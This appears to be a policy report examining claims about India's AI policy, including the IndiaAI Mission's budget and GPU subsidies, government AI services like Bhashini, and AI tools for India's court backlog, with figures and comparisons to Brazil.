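Such cases don't yet add up to a trend in the figures. Spanz's *The state of AI talent in 2025* (2025) reports Zeki's 2025 forecast that India would turn from a provider of AI talent into a consumer of it, but Zeki's own data still showed more people leaving than arriving that year. Zeki sells data on talent and gains attention from bold forecasts. Zeki Data's *US Sets Off Major Global Shift of Top AI Talent* (2025) describes a "dramatic shift" in where AI talent goes.

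The government has tried for years to bring scientists home. Its Ramanujan Fellowship pays Indian researchers abroad to take up posts in India for five years. Its VAJRA scheme brings overseas scientists to Indian institutions for one to three months at a time, which is long enough to start a joint project but too short to supervise a student throughout a doctorate. Neither scheme is specific to AI. *India's AI playbook* (Ray, 2026) credits more recent policies with trying to retain and attract talent, but still describes a high brain drain to richer Western countries.

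## Whether India has an AI policy and uses AI in government

Pitroda told Jha that India has "no policy on AI" and no direction, and that it has "not used AI for our governance". Taken literally, the claims about policy and governance are false. India has had an AI strategy since 2018 and a funded programme since 2024, and government bodies use an official AI translation service on a large scale. "No direction" is an exaggeration, although the programme has spent its money slowly and responsibility for AI is spread across many agencies. A better supported criticism would have been that the government has published very little evidence of AI improving a public service.

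### Strategy, programme, guidelines and law

India has an AI policy in the sense of a strategy, a funded programme, and advisory guidelines for companies and officials, but it has no general law on AI.

NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published a *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* as a discussion paper in June 2018. The paper's five priorities were healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and transport. Eight years later, Pitroda named the first three, along with the courts, which were not among the paper's priorities. The Cabinet did not fund a national programme until almost six years after the paper was published.

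That programme is the IndiaAI Mission, which a division of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology runs, according to the Press Information Bureau. In the Cabinet's announcement of March 2024, which the prime minister's website carries as *Public AI Compute Infrastructure of 10,000 or more GPUs to be Established*, the government promised computing power, Indian foundation models, money for start-ups and tools for safe AI. The Mission has seven parts, or "pillars". In December 2024 the government gave parliament this split of the five-year budget:

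| Pillar | What it mainly pays for | Rs crore | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Subsidised GPU time | 4,563 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre | Indian foundation models | 1,971 | 19.0% |
| Start-up financing | Investment in AI companies | 1,943 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | Courses, fellowships and training labs | 883 | 8.5% |
| Applications | AI tools for public problems | 689 | 6.6% |
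| Datasets | AIKosh, a platform for sharing data | 200 | 1.9% |
| Safe and trusted AI | Safety research and testing | 20 | 0.2% |

A committee that the ministry appointed in July 2025 wrote the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which date from 5 November 2025. It based them on seven principles adapted from a report for the central bank. One is "innovation over restraint", meaning that responsible innovation should come before caution, other things being equal. The committee wanted existing regulators, such as those for banking and telecoms, to deal with AI in their own fields, and concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage".

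The guidelines have little force of their own. That December, Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, told the upper house of parliament that they create no independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies (Press Information Bureau, *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI*, 2025). The Mission has also set up an AI Safety Institute to do research, draft standards and test systems. The institute's pillar has the smallest budget of the Mission's seven, about Rs 20 crore (a little over $2 million) over five years.

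Stanford HAI counts one AI-related law in India between 2016 and 2025. Older laws on information technology and data protection also cover some AI issues. In 2026 the government amended its binding rules for online platforms to deal with deepfakes and other AI-generated content, and gave platforms less time to take such material down, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026).

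The government has since changed its mind about an AI law. On 8 October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, with safety and deepfakes as its main concerns, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He said the "time has come" to regulate AI, according to Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026). Two weeks later he said the risks now justified a law but did not explain what had changed since December, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

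The consultation paper had still not appeared on 6 December, when the ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Such a paper only asks for opinions, so a bill is probably some way off.

India had no general AI law when Pitroda spoke, and it still has none. But his first sentence does not seem to be about the lack of a law, because in the published interview he asked the government to use AI on public problems, such as unsettled court cases, and did not mention regulating it.

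States have policies too. Tamil Nadu published one on safe and ethical AI in 2020. Three weeks before Pitroda's interview, the cabinet of Chhattisgarh, in central India, approved a Rs 500 crore AI mission to support more than 300 start-ups, according to Hindustan Times' *Chhattisgarh cabinet clears ₹500 crore AI Mission; to support over 300 startups* (2026). That is half what the central government budgeted for the IndiaAI Mission in 2026–27, although Chhattisgarh will presumably spread the money over several years.

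### How the IndiaAI Mission works

The government does not own most of the Mission's GPUs. Private companies own them and keep them in their own data centres, and the government subsidises the hours that Indian users rent. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) gives most of the details:

1. Companies bid to supply GPUs at a price per hour. The lowest bid for each type of chip sets the rate, and other bidders can join by matching it. After three rounds of bidding the average rate was nearly Rs 115 an hour, and about Rs 140 for Nvidia's H100.
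2. Start-ups, researchers and public bodies apply for a number of hours, and officials decide how many to grant.
3. The government pays part of the price and the user pays the rest. Sahdev puts the user's rate at about Rs 65 an hour, which is well under a dollar.

If both averages cover the same mix of chips, the subsidy is about Rs 50 an hour, or a little over 40% of the price.

Fourteen companies have won bids to supply GPUs, according to Business Standard. They include Tata Communications, the Reliance group's Jio Platforms and the data-centre company Yotta. In the first round, ten companies agreed to supply 18,693 GPUs, including 12,896 H100s. The government's original target was 10,000 GPUs in all. It now has more than 38,000 and is aiming for 100,000.

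The government has started to take shares in return for some of its help. In June 2026 it was set to acquire 1–2% of the start-up Sarvam in exchange for subsidised computing, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. At the $1.5 billion valuation in Sarvam's funding round, that stake would be worth $15–30 million.

### What the Mission has produced

Prasada gave parliament the latest figures on 6 August 2026, three weeks before Pitroda's interview. According to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), the government had:

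- chosen 20 proposals for Indian foundation models, 12 of them large and eight small, whose developers will keep the intellectual property;
- approved 237 projects for subsidised computing and granted them 93.18 lakh (9.3 million) GPU hours;
- run 11 hackathons and innovation challenges, which led to 62 prototypes and 20 tools that public bodies have deployed;
- approved 58 AI centres of excellence, of which 22 had started work;
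- ordered a computing system of its own for a government data centre in Delhi, with a capacity of about 1.1 exaflops, which takes on the order of a thousand H100s.

He also cited India's third place on Stanford HAI's index.

The hours sound like a lot, but 38,000 GPUs running all year could supply far more:

38,000 × 8,760 hours = 333 million GPU hours

9.3 million ÷ 333 million = 0.028, or 2.8%

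On average, each project received enough to run four or five GPUs for a year. That suits a university group or a small company adapting an existing model, but it is far too little to train a large model from scratch.

The 2.8% counts only subsidised hours that the government has granted, so it does not show how busy the chips are. Suppliers may sell other hours commercially, and users may not have used all the hours they were granted. The government also did not say over what period it granted them. The calculation includes all 38,000 GPUs, some of which companies may have promised but not yet installed.

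The figure for hours probably also leaves out the Mission's biggest users. *India AI Mission* (2026), a budget analysis by the Bengaluru think tank Takshashila Institution, puts computing subsidies at more than Rs 1,100 crore by February 2026. Over 85% of that went to developers of Indian generative models, such as Sarvam and BharatGen. Dividing Rs 1,100 crore by 9.3 million hours gives almost Rs 1,200 an hour, ten times the average price. The two figures can't cover the same computing time, so the 237 projects presumably exclude most of what the model developers received.

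At Rs 115 an hour, the Rs 1,100 crore subsidy would buy about 96 million GPU hours, or 29% of what the 38,000 chips could supply in a year. This is also a rough estimate, because the subsidy would buy more hours if users paid part of the price, and it may cover more than one year.

In October an unnamed senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The suppliers had asked to sell computing time worldwide, and the government agreed so that they could stay profitable until Indian demand grew. Foreign customers will have to pay commercial rates, because the subsidy that keeps prices low for Indian users doesn't cover them.

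The officials did not explain why demand is low. One likely reason is that few Indian teams can train a model, given the shortage of people with doctorates. A company that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model needs much less computing, and it can pay the model's owner for each use instead of renting GPUs. Indians don't use all of the public pool of GPUs even though it is tiny by world standards, which complicates the usual complaint that India is behind because it has too few chips.

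The government's response is to take on more of the risk. In the latest round, for 10,000 more GPUs, it plans to buy five years of computing time from the winners in advance and hand it out as people apply. If it bought every hour at the earlier average price, the bill would be:

10,000 × 8,760 × 5 × Rs 115 = about Rs 5,000 crore

That is more than the Mission's entire computing budget, so the government will need lower prices, fewer hours, new money or large payments from users. It will also pay for any unused hours.

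### Whether the Mission has a direction

The government's stated aims are close to Pitroda's. In the guidelines' preface, the principal scientific adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, listed diagnosing patients in rural areas, teaching in local languages and helping farmers cope with the climate as uses for AI. The Takshashila Institution, which is independent of the government, found that official spending seems to favour uses that benefit ordinary people. All 11 mentions of AI in the 2026 budget speech were about such uses. The subsidised language models are also partly meant to let citizens use public services in their own languages.

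Some prominent people in the industry support this approach, including Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the IT company Infosys. He argued that India could lead the next phase of AI by building applications at scale instead of competing over chips and large models, according to IANS's *India poised to lead next phase of AI revolution* (2026). Three weeks later, Pitroda told the same agency that India had no direction.

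The government presented these aims at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The summit was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul and Paris. The earlier meetings had started with the dangers of advanced AI, while the Indian hosts put more weight on its uses in developing countries. The summit shows what the government wants to be known for, but it doesn't show that anything changed in ministries or district offices.

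Vaishnaw also outlined a second phase of the Mission there. It would put more into research, spread AI more widely and help small businesses, according to telecomlive.in's *Union Minster Ashwini Vaishnaw outlines IndiaAI Mission 2.0* (2026). Bizz Buzz's *AI Mission 2.0 to launch soon; IndiaAI to add 20,000 GPUs* (2026) adds that he planned 20,000 more GPUs. In January he had promised a bigger budget and said the first phase would end in five or six months, as Athrady reported in *Centre to roll out India AI Mission 2.0 with bigger funding*. That would have been by July, but by early December there was no sign that the Cabinet had approved the second phase.

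The money has moved slowly as well. The Takshashila Institution gives these figures:

| Financial year | IndiaAI Mission, Rs crore |
|---|---|
| 2024–25, actual spending | 19 |
| 2025–26, original budget | 2,000 |
| 2025–26, revised estimate | 800 |
| 2026–27, budget | 1,000 |

If the Mission spends all of the revised estimate and the new budget, it will have used about Rs 1,820 crore by March 2027, or 18% of its five-year outlay in three years. The Rs 1,100 crore of computing subsidies must include money promised but not yet paid, since the Mission expected to have spent only about Rs 820 crore in total by March 2026.

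A programme can have direction and still spend slowly. Bidding rounds take time, and the government pays for GPU time as people use it, so low demand means low spending. But the government budgeted Rs 2,000 crore and then expected to spend Rs 800 crore, so it misjudged either how fast it could work or how many people wanted its help.

#### Too much for chips and too little for data

Sahdev, a physicist at the University of North Carolina, objects to the Mission's spending on computing. He argues that computing gets cheaper every year without India's help, so subsidizing it mostly gives India access a few years sooner. Meanwhile, data in Indian languages is getting scarcer because machine-written text is filling the internet, the last speakers of some languages are dying, and stricter privacy rules make large collections harder to assemble. He wants further funding to go to recording speakers,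 who would consent and be paid, and to scanning court records, land records and radio archives.

The budget supports his case, since the datasets pillar gets less than 2% of the money and the computing pillar gets 44%. Low demand for GPUs also strengthens it, because adding computing time helps little if nobody uses it.

He is less convincing when he describes the Mission as buying chips that will soon be scrap. The suppliers own nearly all of the chips and bear the loss as they fall in value, though the new five-year purchases will shift some of that loss to the government. Data collection is also cheap compared with GPUs, so a small share of the budget may buy more data than it appears to. AIKosh already held more than 9,500 datasets in February 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau, but that count doesn't measure how good they are or whether anybody uses them.

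By Pitroda's standard, the applications pillar matters more than models or computing. It pays for AI tools that address public problems, and it has 6.6% of the budget. The government can fairly reply that these tools depend on models and computing. Still, somebody who wanted to help litigants and farmers first would probably have given applications a larger share.

#### Dependence on foreign firms

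Other critics worry that India relies too much on foreign technology. In Business Standard's *Four priorities for India's AI policy* (2026), the economist Nitin Desai called for a policy to stop India becoming "a loser dependent on others". He wants computing located in India and Indian models that are fairly free of control by owners or the government. He would judge success by whether Indians choose such models over American and Chinese ones. Nirupama Rao, a former foreign secretary, argued that avoiding dependence is too modest a goal and that India should turn its size, talent and digital systems into lasting bargaining power, according to IANS's *India must build ‘strategic agency’ in AI, not just autonomy* (2026).

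The Mission does some of what Desai wants, since it subsidises Indian models on machines in India. But the chips come from American companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and Indian policy is unlikely to change that soon. The critics also want different things. Spending more on Indian models and data centres would please Desai but leave less for the applications that Nilekani favours.

#### Whether public bodies can absorb the tools

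A third complaint is that the state lacks the capacity to use the AI it pays for. Sachdeva makes this complaint in the title of an August 2026 article, *India's AI problem isn't ambition, it's absorption*. A department may have access to a good model but lack clean records, staff who can judge a supplier's claims, or an official willing to change how the office works.

The government's own advisers on the guidelines committee recommended training officials to buy and use AI responsibly. They also found that several agencies share responsibility for AI. The IT ministry leads on policy, NITI Aayog on strategy, and the central bank and other regulators on their own sectors. To coordinate them, the committee proposed a permanent AI Governance Group, advised by a panel of experts. This divided responsibility is probably the best support for Pitroda's second sentence, because a country can have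 sensible aims but nobody with the authority to make departments pursue them.

### How the government uses AI

A government AI tool can go through four stages: a minister announces it, a department pilots it, officials deploy it for routine work, and someone measures whether the service has improved. Governments tend to report the early stages. Pitroda's claim that India has "not used AI" is false if officials have deployed even one tool.

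The Indian government uses AI in Bhashini, a language service that the IT ministry launched in 2022. It covers the 22 languages listed in India's constitution, and departments connect their websites, apps or phone lines to it. When a citizen speaks, one model turns the speech into text and another translates it. The department's system finds an answer, which Bhashini translates back and can read aloud. A woman who speaks only Odia could in principle ask about her pension from an office that keeps its records in Hindi. Many departments share the service, so they don't each have to build their own.

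Bhashini reportedly handled around 2.5 billion API calls (requests from a piece of software) in 2026, according to Sahdev, writing in early August. A spoken question and its answer can take six calls (recognising, translating and speaking in each direction), and a department that translates its whole website makes many calls without any citizen being involved. Sahdev therefore overstates the figure's meaning by describing each call as a human being bringing a sentence to a machine. Even at six calls per exchange, 2.5 billion calls would amount to more than 400 million exchanges. If the reported figure is anywhere near right, Bhashini is in routine use on a national scale.

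Other AI systems serve many departments or the whole country. The central government's portal for public complaints uses AI, developed with the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur, to group similar complaints and help officials find their causes. The department for telecom, Pitroda's old field, compares the photographs on SIM-card applications to catch people who register many numbers under different names, and says it has cut off millions of connections as a result. Courts, schools, clinics and farm services also have AI tools, at different stages.

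The Mission has added less. Its 20 deployed tools are few for a country with more than 50 central ministries and 36 states and territories, and the summary given to parliament did not name them or give their user numbers. The 62 prototypes are pilots at best, and the second phase has only been announced.

Measured effects are much harder to find. The government reports hours, datasets, prototypes and calls, but seems not to have published figures that would show how well these systems work. For Bhashini, those would be the error rate in each language and the number of people who completed an application they would otherwise have abandoned. For the complaints portal, they would show how long similar complaints took to resolve with and without the AI, and whether the people who complained were satisfied. For the SIM checks, they would include the number of honest customers who lost their phone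 numbers by mistake.

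## Using AI to reduce India's backlog of court cases

Pitroda's most specific proposal was for the courts. "Can I use AI to settle my court cases?" he asked in the IANS interview. India had about 56 million undecided cases in July 2026, about three million more than a year earlier. Its courts already use AI to translate judgments and record witnesses, but most of their other AI tools are still pilots, and there seem to be no published measurements of the time they save. Even if AI helped judges dispose of 10% more cases, the backlog would probably keep growing, though more slowly.

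### What "settling" a case could mean

An AI system could reduce the backlog by deciding cases itself. It could also help the two sides settle without a ruling, perhaps by showing them what courts awarded in similar disputes, or take over some of the clerical work so that judges decide sooner.

Pitroda didn't say which he meant. He followed his question with the single word "Finish", which might suggest outright decisions, but that is weak evidence. The choice matters because India's Supreme Court has ruled out decisions by machines, and most pending cases are criminal prosecutions, which the parties usually can't settle between themselves. Indian courts have mainly tried the clerical uses.

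### The size and age of the backlog

The National Judicial Data Grid, a public dashboard, tracks cases in the Supreme Court, the 25 High Courts, and the district and subordinate courts. Bar and Bench's *26 cases pending in Supreme Court for 30+ years* gives the government's figures for late July 2026. The shares of older cases in the district courts come from Data For India's *Judicial pendency in India*, which used the same dashboard in March.

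| Courts | Pending cases | Over 5 years old | Over 10 years old | Over 30 years old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 95,936 | 26% | 11% | 26 cases |
| High Courts | 6.38 million | 46% | 25% | 80,634 cases |
| District and subordinate courts | 49.8 million | nearly a third | about a tenth | 81,275 cases |

Almost nine in ten pending cases are in the district courts. The oldest are in the High Courts, and the Allahabad High Court, which serves Uttar Pradesh, has two thirds of the High Court cases that have been pending for more than 30 years.

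A year earlier, the district courts had 46.7 million pending cases, according to the Ministry of Law and Justice. Their backlog grew by about 3.1 million in 12 months. By mid-November, the total for all courts had passed 58 million, according to *7,300 district judiciary posts vacant, 5.8 crore cases pending across India* (Mohanty, 2026). If that figure is right, the backlog has grown faster since July.

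These numbers are hard to reconcile with the government's claim in *The Digital Transformation of the Indian Judiciary* (Press Information Bureau, August 2026) that courts have consistently disposed of more cases each year than people file. If they had, the backlog would have shrunk. But Data For India found that new cases outnumbered disposals in most years between 2018 and 2025, and that the backlog rose by 80% over the last decade.

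Courts measure their progress by the clearance rate, the number of cases disposed of in a period divided by the number filed in that period. A rate below 100% means the backlog is growing. The district courts of Bihar had a clearance rate of 89.77% between January and November 2025, with 841,852 cases filed and 755,712 disposed of, according to Patna High Court's *Case Clearance Rate (C.C.R.) in District Courts of Bihar* (2025).

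Gujarat, the only state whose district courts reduced their backlog over the decade, shows how quickly such gains can disappear. Its courts disposed of 68% more cases in 2025 than in 2022, a far bigger increase than one could reasonably expect from a transcription tool. But filings doubled over the same three years, so the clearance rate fell from 118% to 97%, according to Gujarat High Court's *Yearwise Case Clearance Rate (CCR) of High Court of Gujarat*.

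### How long it would take to clear

If a court has 100 pending cases and each year receives 50 new ones and decides 50, its backlog stays at 100. If the judge becomes 10% faster, the court decides 55 cases a year and the backlog falls by five a year, so clearing it takes 20 years. A small gain in speed can eventually clear a large backlog, but only if the court was already keeping up with new cases.

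India's district courts have about 50 million pending cases. Suppose they receive 24 million new ones a year and dispose of the same number. With 10% more disposals:

24 million × 10% = 2.4 million fewer pending cases a year

50 million ÷ 2.4 million = about 21 years

The 24 million figure is an assumption, but a plausible one. Gujarat and Bihar, which have roughly 14% of India's people, together received about 3.5 million cases in 2025. At the same rate per person, the whole country would have received about 25 million. This check is crude because people in Gujarat file about five times as many cases per head as people in Bihar.

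The other assumption, that disposals match filings, is too kind to the courts. If 24 million cases came in and the backlog grew by 3.1 million, the courts disposed of only about 20.9 million. Ten per cent more would be 23 million, and the backlog would still grow by a million a year. On these figures, the courts need:

- about 15% more disposals to stop the backlog growing;
- about 39% more to clear it in ten years.

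Some of the recorded growth may come from clerks entering old cases into the database, which would make the real gap smaller. The courts also don't need to reduce the number of pending cases to zero. Few people would call it a crisis if every case took exactly a year, yet 24 million cases would then be pending at any time.

AI may well increase the number of filings. Lawyers and litigants can draft a claim with a chatbot in minutes. Automatic enforcement also adds cases. Traffic cameras generated 5,535 new criminal cases in Odisha in January 2026, according to the Orissa High Court's *Institution, Disposal, Pendency and Case Clearance Rate* (2026).

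### What AI does between filing and judgment

AI could save time at almost every step of a court case. In a dispute over a field, for example, the owner's lawyer files a claim, and court staff check it for defects. The other side replies, witnesses give evidence, the lawyers argue and the judge writes a decision. If the loser appeals, a higher court may need the papers translated.

The table shows the status of the main tools, based on the government's August account and a November report by the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026).

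| Task | Tool | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding defects in filings | Supreme Court tool built with the Indian Institute of Technology Madras | Prototype, open to 200 lawyers |
| Recording witnesses | Adalat AI | Compulsory in Kerala's district courts |
| Transcribing lawyers' arguments | Supreme Court transcripts of major constitutional hearings | Pilot |
| Dictating and translating orders | ASR-SHRUTI and PANINI | Pilot |
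| Legal research | SUPACE | Still experimental |
| Legal research | LegRAA | Pilot |
| Translating judgments | SUVAS | Large-scale use, in more than 15 languages |
| Grouping similar cases | None on the government's list | – |
| Scheduling hearings | None on the government's list | – |

#### Checking the papers

Court staff return filings with faults such as a missing signature or an illegible page, and the lawyer has to correct them before the case can go ahead. The Madras tool flags these kinds of faults in electronic filings at once. It also extracts details such as the parties' names for the court's database.

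This could save litigants some weeks, but only where lawyers file electronically. Indian courts had received a total of 12.5 million electronic filings by June 2026, about half of one year's new cases by the estimate above, so most cases must still arrive on paper. Also, the prototype is for the Supreme Court, which has fewer than 0.2% of India's pending cases.

#### Recording evidence

Transcription is probably the most useful of these tools for reducing the backlog. In many Indian trial courts, after a witness answers a question, everyone else waits while the judge dictates a version of the answer and a stenographer types it. Speech recognition can produce the text as the witness speaks, and it helps most in the many courts that are short of stenographers.

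If a judge spends a third of the day on dictation and the software halves this, the judge gains a sixth of the day, enough to hear 20% more cases of the same length. If every district court achieved this, the national backlog would just about stop growing. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of courtrooms with and without the software, though Kerala's courts would be a good place to make one.

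Checking the text will use up some of the time saved. An officer has to review and certify every AI transcript under the Supreme Court's proposed rules, and a person must verify every translation. That seems right, since a missing "not" in a witness's evidence could send someone to prison.

#### Finding the law

SUPACE was meant to extract facts from case files and find relevant precedents for judges. The Supreme Court's then chief justice, S.A. Bobde, launched it on 6 April 2021, according to NLU Jodhpur, a law university. It was still experimental more than five and a half years later. LegRAA, a newer assistant, also analyses documents and searches the law for judges.

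Research tools help most in appeals that depend on a difficult legal question, and would help little in a theft trial where the law is simple and the witness hasn't appeared.

#### Translation

The courts had translated more than 83,000 judgments into Indian languages by March 2025, including 36,344 into Hindi. The government lists this work among its pilots, which understates its scale. These translations help people read the results of finished cases, but to shorten cases, the courts would need to translate the evidence and lower-court orders that judges must read before hearing an appeal.

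#### Grouping and scheduling

Many cases raise the same question, such as whether a class of employees qualifies for a certain pension. Software can compare the text of filings to find matching cases and suggest that one bench hear them together. A single ruling might then dispose of hundreds of cases. Scheduling software could estimate how long each hearing will take, so that a court doesn't call 80 cases on a day when it can hear 30.

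The Supreme Court's draft rules would allow AI for scheduling and for deciding which cases to hear first. Both uses could do more to reduce the backlog than another AI research assistant, but neither is on the government's list.

### Delays that the software leaves alone

More than 7,300 posts for district judges and nearly 300 for High Court judges were vacant in November 2026, about a quarter of the total. Mohanty quotes S.R. Singh, a retired judge, who said that the authorities start to fill a High Court post only after a judge retires, although they know the retirement date years ahead. The file then goes back and forth between judges, the law ministry and the Intelligence Bureau for one to nearly three years.

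If a quarter of judges' posts are vacant, filling them would increase the number of judges by a third. If the new judges worked as fast as the existing ones, the courts would also decide a third more cases, more than twice the increase needed to stop the backlog growing. The gain would probably be smaller in practice. Data For India cites a 2018 analysis by the research group Daksh that found only a weak link between the number of judges and the clearance rate.

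One reason is that a judge can't do much when other people are absent. Most pending cases in the district courts are waiting for witnesses to appear. Lawyers also ask for adjournments or fail to come, and higher courts halt cases while they consider a related point. The dashboard records reasons for delay in nearly 20 million district cases, about three quarters of them criminal, according to ThePrint's *‘Tareekh pe tareekh’ is not it* (2025). The Hindi phrase means "date after date", a common complaint about adjournments. An AI system could remind a witness to come or warn a judge that a lawyer has already asked for six postponements, but the judge would still have to decide whether to refuse another.

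Serving notice is another old problem, because a case can't normally proceed until the other side has been told about it. Court officers in 6,895 courts can now use an app that records by GPS where they delivered a summons. The app is ordinary digitisation and can't find a defendant who has moved away, but it may do more good than some of the AI tools.

Ministries could also reduce the backlog without new technology by dropping weak appeals. Governments were the appellants in 73% of the cases that the Supreme Court admitted, according to research by Aparna Chandra, Sital Kalantry and William Hubbard that Data For India cites. In tax cases, governments won less than half the time.

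The law minister, Arjun Ram Meghwal, told parliament in July that disposing of cases is within the judiciary's "exclusive domain", as The New Indian Express' *More than 96,000 cases pending in SC* (2026) reports. That is fair for judgments, so a technology mission for the courts would need the judges' agreement. But the government helps appoint judges, pays for the courts and files many of the cases.

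### Money and rules

The third phase of the e-Courts project, the national programme to digitise the courts, runs from 2023 to 2027 and has a budget of Rs 7,210 crore. Of this, Rs 53.57 crore (0.7%) is for AI and related technology, which is less than Rs 10 for each pending case. Pitroda has a point if he means that India has never made a serious national effort to use AI to reduce the backlog.

High Courts have set different rules on AI. In July 2025 the Kerala High Court barred district judges from using AI to reach findings, orders or judgments, but allowed approved tools for other work. It later made Adalat AI compulsory for recording witness testimony. The Gujarat High Court's policy was more cautious and stressed the danger of relying too much on AI, according to LiveLaw's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence In Indian Judiciary*.

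The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) would set national rules. They went out for public comment in June and were still a draft in late November. They would cover every court and tribunal, once the chief justice of each High Court brings them into force there. Courts would have to presume in favour of adopting AI responsibly, and anyone who refused a tool would have to give written reasons.

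The draft would bar courts from reaching a decision by algorithm alone, or from using AI to score whether an accused person is likely to flee, deserves bail or is telling the truth. It describes these bans as absolute, so no authority could relax them.

In *Response Paper to the Supreme Court of India’s Draft Regulations*, Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R object that the draft leaves the judiciary vulnerable to "corporate capture". The worry is reasonable, since a court that can't function without one company's software has little bargaining power when the contract comes up for renewal. Another weakness is that the draft lets an officer skip checking an AI system's output if they record their reasons in writing. That exception looks unwise given events since June.

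### Invented judgments

AI language models sometimes produce "hallucinations", plausible statements that are false. In legal work, these are often convincing citations to judgments that don't exist.

One such case began with a property dispute in Andhra Pradesh. In August 2025 a trial court relied on four earlier judgments to dismiss the defendants' objections to a report on the property. The defendants pointed out that all four were fake. The High Court accepted that AI had generated them and added a word of caution, but upheld the decision. On 27 February 2026, in *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, the Supreme Court declared that basing a decision on fake judgments was "misconduct", not merely an error.

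In July 2026 the same two judges went further in a case about the insolvency of Essel Infraprojects. They set aside a company tribunal's ruling, and the appeal ruling that had upheld it, because the tribunal had relied on invented precedents. Thyagarajan reports in *Supreme Court sets aside NCLT judgment for relying on hallucinated AI-generated citations* that they held such a ruling to be "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if the fake material had no direct bearing on the result. Lawyers who cite judgments without checking them also commit misconduct.

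Invented citations have continued to appear in court despite the warnings. The Bombay High Court has ordered a party to pay costs over them, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Fake Judgments Under Fire*. In October the Supreme Court found suspected fakes in a set of cases that one side had filed with it, according to LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags AI-Generated Fake Judgments In Compilation Filed By Party* (2026).

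These failures can lengthen the backlog. When the Supreme Court voids a ruling, a court usually has to hear the dispute again. Lawyers must also check the other side's citations.

The court has said that it doesn't want to prevent the use of AI. According to Shrivastava in *Use of AI Generated Fake Judgments*, the court blamed the invented citations partly on India's lack of its own large language models. That explanation is doubtful, because an Indian model can invent a citation just as easily as an American one. A better remedy is to have software look up each citation in an official database before the court accepts the document. This is simple, and the draft rules already permit it.

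### Whether a machine should decide small cases

Indian judges' objections to machine decisions would remain even if the software made few mistakes. A judge has to weigh the evidence, apply the law and explain the result, and SCC Online's *artificial intelligence in trial courts India legal analysis* calls reasons the "heart and soul" of a judicial order. The losing party needs those reasons to accept the decision or appeal it. An AI system can write fluent reasons, but they may not be what produced its answer. The losing party also cannot hold the system responsible. The Supreme Court said in July that humans must have total control over judging at every stage.

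The usual reply is that this standard suits a murder trial better than a parking fine. Somebody who has waited three years over a small unpaid bill might gladly accept an instant decision from a machine if they could appeal to a human judge. Existing courts also make mistakes, and long delays are a kind of injustice.

India already does something close to this for traffic offences. A camera or an officer issues a challan (a traffic ticket), and the driver can pay online through a "virtual court" or contest it. The 31 virtual courts have received 113 million challans, which the government says are worth Rs 1,135.79 crore. That is only about Rs 100 each, well below the usual fine for even a minor offence, so the sum is probably what drivers have paid. If so, most of the tickets remain unpaid, and a fast decision is of limited use if nobody enforces it.

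The right of appeal is also a weaker protection than it sounds. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used automated calculations to demand repayments from people on welfare. They could ask for a review, but the government wrongly pursued more than 400,000 people before it abandoned the method in 2019. Many of them paid because they assumed the computer was right or found the thought of a dispute too stressful. Poor litigants in India would have at least as much trouble challenging an AI's decision.

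An AI pilot could still make sense for small claims over money, if both sides agreed to it and either could get a fresh hearing before a judge at no cost. The draft rules would forbid even such a pilot inside the courts. Parliament could get around the ban by turning minor offences into administrative penalties, which officials would impose and judges would see only on appeal. This would cut court filings whether or not the officials used AI.

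### Helping the parties to agree

Online dispute resolution handles disputes on a website or app instead of in court. The parties upload their documents and exchange offers, and if they can't agree, a human mediator or arbitrator steps in. AI can collect each side's account, summarise the points in dispute, translate messages and draft the agreement.

India already has such systems, mostly in finance. The central bank has required payment companies to offer online resolution for failed transactions since 2021, and the stock-market regulator set up a portal for investors' disputes in 2023. Much of this needs little AI. If a bank's records show that a payment failed, software can trigger the refund by a fixed rule.

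The Canadian province of British Columbia has made the idea part of its justice system through its Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars. A free online guide asks questions, explains the law and offers template letters, and many people need no further help. The others can negotiate online, and a human member of the tribunal decides any dispute they can't settle. India could adopt most of this system without having a machine decide cases.

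An app that suggests compromises could reach roughly a third of the backlog at most. About 23% of the district courts' pending cases, or some 11 million, are civil. The rest are criminal, but the parties can settle some of those too, notably the more than four million cases about bounced cheques. The app would settle fewer in practice, since many people who have been fighting over land for 20 years won't accept a compromise it suggests. New disputes are a better target, since keeping one out of court lowers the future backlog by as much as a judge deciding a case.

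Litigants are more willing to settle if they know their chances, which AI could estimate from past judgments. The Supreme Court's draft bans predicting outcomes in court processes, but it may not stop a private mediation service from offering such predictions.

### What happened in Brazil

Pitroda said that courts in Latin America have similar problems. Brazil's backlog is larger than India's, with about 84 million pending cases at the end of 2023, though Brazil has less than a sixth of India's population. It has roughly 18,000 judges, nearly as many as India. Brazil began using AI in its courts earlier than most countries.

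Brazil's Supreme Federal Court started work on a tool called Victor with the University of Brasília in 2018. When the court decides a question of general importance, lower courts apply the answer to every similar case. Victor reads an incoming appeal and identifies which of these questions it raises. Dias Toffoli, then the court's president, said Victor did in five seconds what took a staff member 40 minutes or more. In the state of Pernambuco, a tool called Elis sorted about 80,000 tax suits in 15 days, according to the state's court. Staff had needed about a year and a half to sort 70,000.

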